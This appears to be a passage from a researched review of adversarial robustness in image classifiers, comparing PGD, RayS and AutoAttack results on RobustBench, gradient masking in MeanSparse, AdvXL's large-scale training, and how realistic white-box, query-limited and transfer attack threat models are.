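RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its late-2020 ranking can be used to check the warnings in the RayS paper. The first two columns of figures below are from Chen and Gu's tests on CIFAR-10, and the third is from the leaderboard. The budgets are nearly the same, about 8/255, and the networks are probably the same published ones.

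| Training method | PGD, cross-entropy | RayS | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 56.3% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1% | 42.5% | 34.2% |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 44.5% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 46.9% | 36.5% |

PGD, a white-box attack, overestimated the robust accuracy of TRADES by about 3 points and that of the other three methods by 26 to 39. RayS, a black-box attack, was weaker than PGD on TRADES but stronger on the other three, so comparing the two attacks correctly showed which PGD results were far off. RayS still overestimated the accuracy of those three methods by 8 to 10 points. A black-box attack can therefore reveal a faulty white-box test, but may not measure robustness accurately.

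Four other defences on the same list kept less than 2% accuracy, and an ordinary network with 94.8% clean accuracy kept 0%. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 kept 44.0%, close to the 45.8% reported in their paper.

AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Its results are still upper limits on a model's robust accuracy. Talluri cites an attack by Guo and others that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models by handling cases where one part of the loss dominates the gradient. RobustBench accepts only models that meet three restrictions, because its maintainers don't expect a fixed set of attacks to work on every design. Its accompanying paper, *RobustBench*, also invites attacks designed for particular defences, especially where AutoAttack outputs a warning that its result may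 be too high. For the top entry in 2020, the leaderboard used the 65.87% reported in the model's own paper, because AutoAttack had found slightly fewer adversarial examples than that paper's evaluation.

### The best robust accuracies

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 models from RobustBench. The table gives the top entry in each category and a model from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) that scored higher than the top ImageNet entry. All figures are accuracies under AutoAttack.

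| Images | Norm and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | MeanSparse |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | MeanSparse |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | MeanSparse |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.12% | MeanSparse |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% | AdvXL |

The record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L∞ attacks has risen by about nine percentage points since late 2020. Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so these records are weak evidence of what a defender could achieve with 2026 methods. The ImageNet perturbation budget is a quarter of the one Corbino used on the peppers.

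Robust classifiers are also less accurate on clean images. Bunzel gives 99.5% for the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and 91.0% for the best on ImageNet. Some of the gap between these and the robust classifiers comes from newer designs and more training data. The robust ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design.

AdvXL's lead comes from its scale. Wang, Li and their colleagues adversarially trained a vision transformer with about a billion weights on more than a billion images from the web. To reduce computation, they used small images and two-step attacks for most of the training, then finished with larger images and three-step attacks. They trained the model only against L∞ perturbations, but it also kept 70.4% accuracy under an L2 budget of 2.

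The MeanSparse records again raise the question of masking. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) adds a filter before each activation function in networks that others had adversarially trained. The filter replaces a feature's value with the feature's average whenever the two are close. If the average is 2 and the threshold is 0.25, a value of 2.24 becomes 2, while 2.26 passes through unchanged. Changes within the threshold have no effect, which is a real obstacle to an attacker. But the derivative there is zero, so it doesn't reflect the jump at 2.25.

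Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the filter masks the gradient and that this could explain the improvement against white-box attacks. They report that the networks also became more robust to black-box attacks, and that an attack designed around the filter lowered the robust accuracy only slightly. Without the filter, the same networks scored 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 59.56% on ImageNet, so masking could account for at most 1.6 and 2.6 points of the respective L∞ records.

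Differences of that size can also come from the choice of test images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports an AutoAttack accuracy of 62.3% for what appears to be the same Swin-L network that scored 59.56% before Amini and colleagues added the filter. The 62.3% comes from a random sample of 1,000 photographs and has a standard error of about 1.5 points, while RobustBench uses 5,000 photographs.

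Robust accuracy measures only how well a classifier handles small changes to natural photographs. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator and a search that relied only on the models' scores to create pictures that two robust classifiers confidently labeled differently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The labels from seventeen other robust models matched a person's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The results show that some category boundaries in robust models still differ from people's, although the pictures aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense because they don't start from a photograph with a known label.

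### How much does a real attacker know?

An ordinary network's robust accuracy of 0% is measured against an attacker who has its weights. Brendel and colleagues argue that neither gradients nor scores are available in most real applications, and they mention face recognition, self-driving cars and voice assistants. On this view, a test that assumes full knowledge of the network overstates the danger to a service that returns only labels and limits queries.

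Black-box attacks often fail when the attacker needs a specific wrong label. With a limit of 1,000 queries, GuidedRay reached the chosen label on only 24.6% of ImageNet photographs, even with a budget of 51 levels. In tests by Liu and colleagues, which used no queries, targeted examples made on a single substitute model worked at most 4% of the time. Making a face-recognition service return one particular name is therefore much harder than a white-box test suggests.

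The same limit of 1,000 queries is much less effective when the attacker will accept any wrong label. RayS succeeded with a median of 296 queries using only labels, so the limit would have stopped only a minority of its attacks. A limit low enough to stop most of them could also affect ordinary customers, who may have hundreds of photographs to classify.

Query limits don't help if the attacker already has the weights. The RobustBench library offers more than 80 robust models for download, and anyone with MATLAB can obtain SqueezeNet. A company that builds its product on a public model gives attackers white-box access without intending to. If it retrains the model on its own data first, the public version is still an obvious substitute model for attackers to use.

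Transfer attacks also avoid query limits, because the adversarial examples are made on substitute models. Untargeted examples made on four substitutes fooled another ImageNet network 94–100% of the time, though the changes to the images were large. Clarifai's image classifier also mislabelled most of the untargeted images that Liu and colleagues sent it. In newer tests with smaller changes and a single substitute, the best attack still made most target models misclassify about half of the images.

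The evidence on both sides comes mostly from the laboratory. The query counts come from running published algorithms against researchers' own networks, and a better algorithm could lower them. Most of the transfer rates are for substitutes and targets trained on the same ImageNet photographs, which favours the attacker. The tests on commercial services from Clarifai, Google and MetaMind date from 2016 to 2018, and some consist of a few selected examples. Talluri found that none of the nine sources in the review was a field study of attacks on systems in use, so they can't show how often attackers get the weights or a good substitute.

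Full-knowledge tests can also understate the danger, because they restrict what the attacker may change. Talluri describes a benchmark by Dai and others that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing. A robust accuracy of 62% at 4/255 may understate a model's safety against an attacker with 100 queries and no substitute model, and overstate it against one who crops or blurs the picture.
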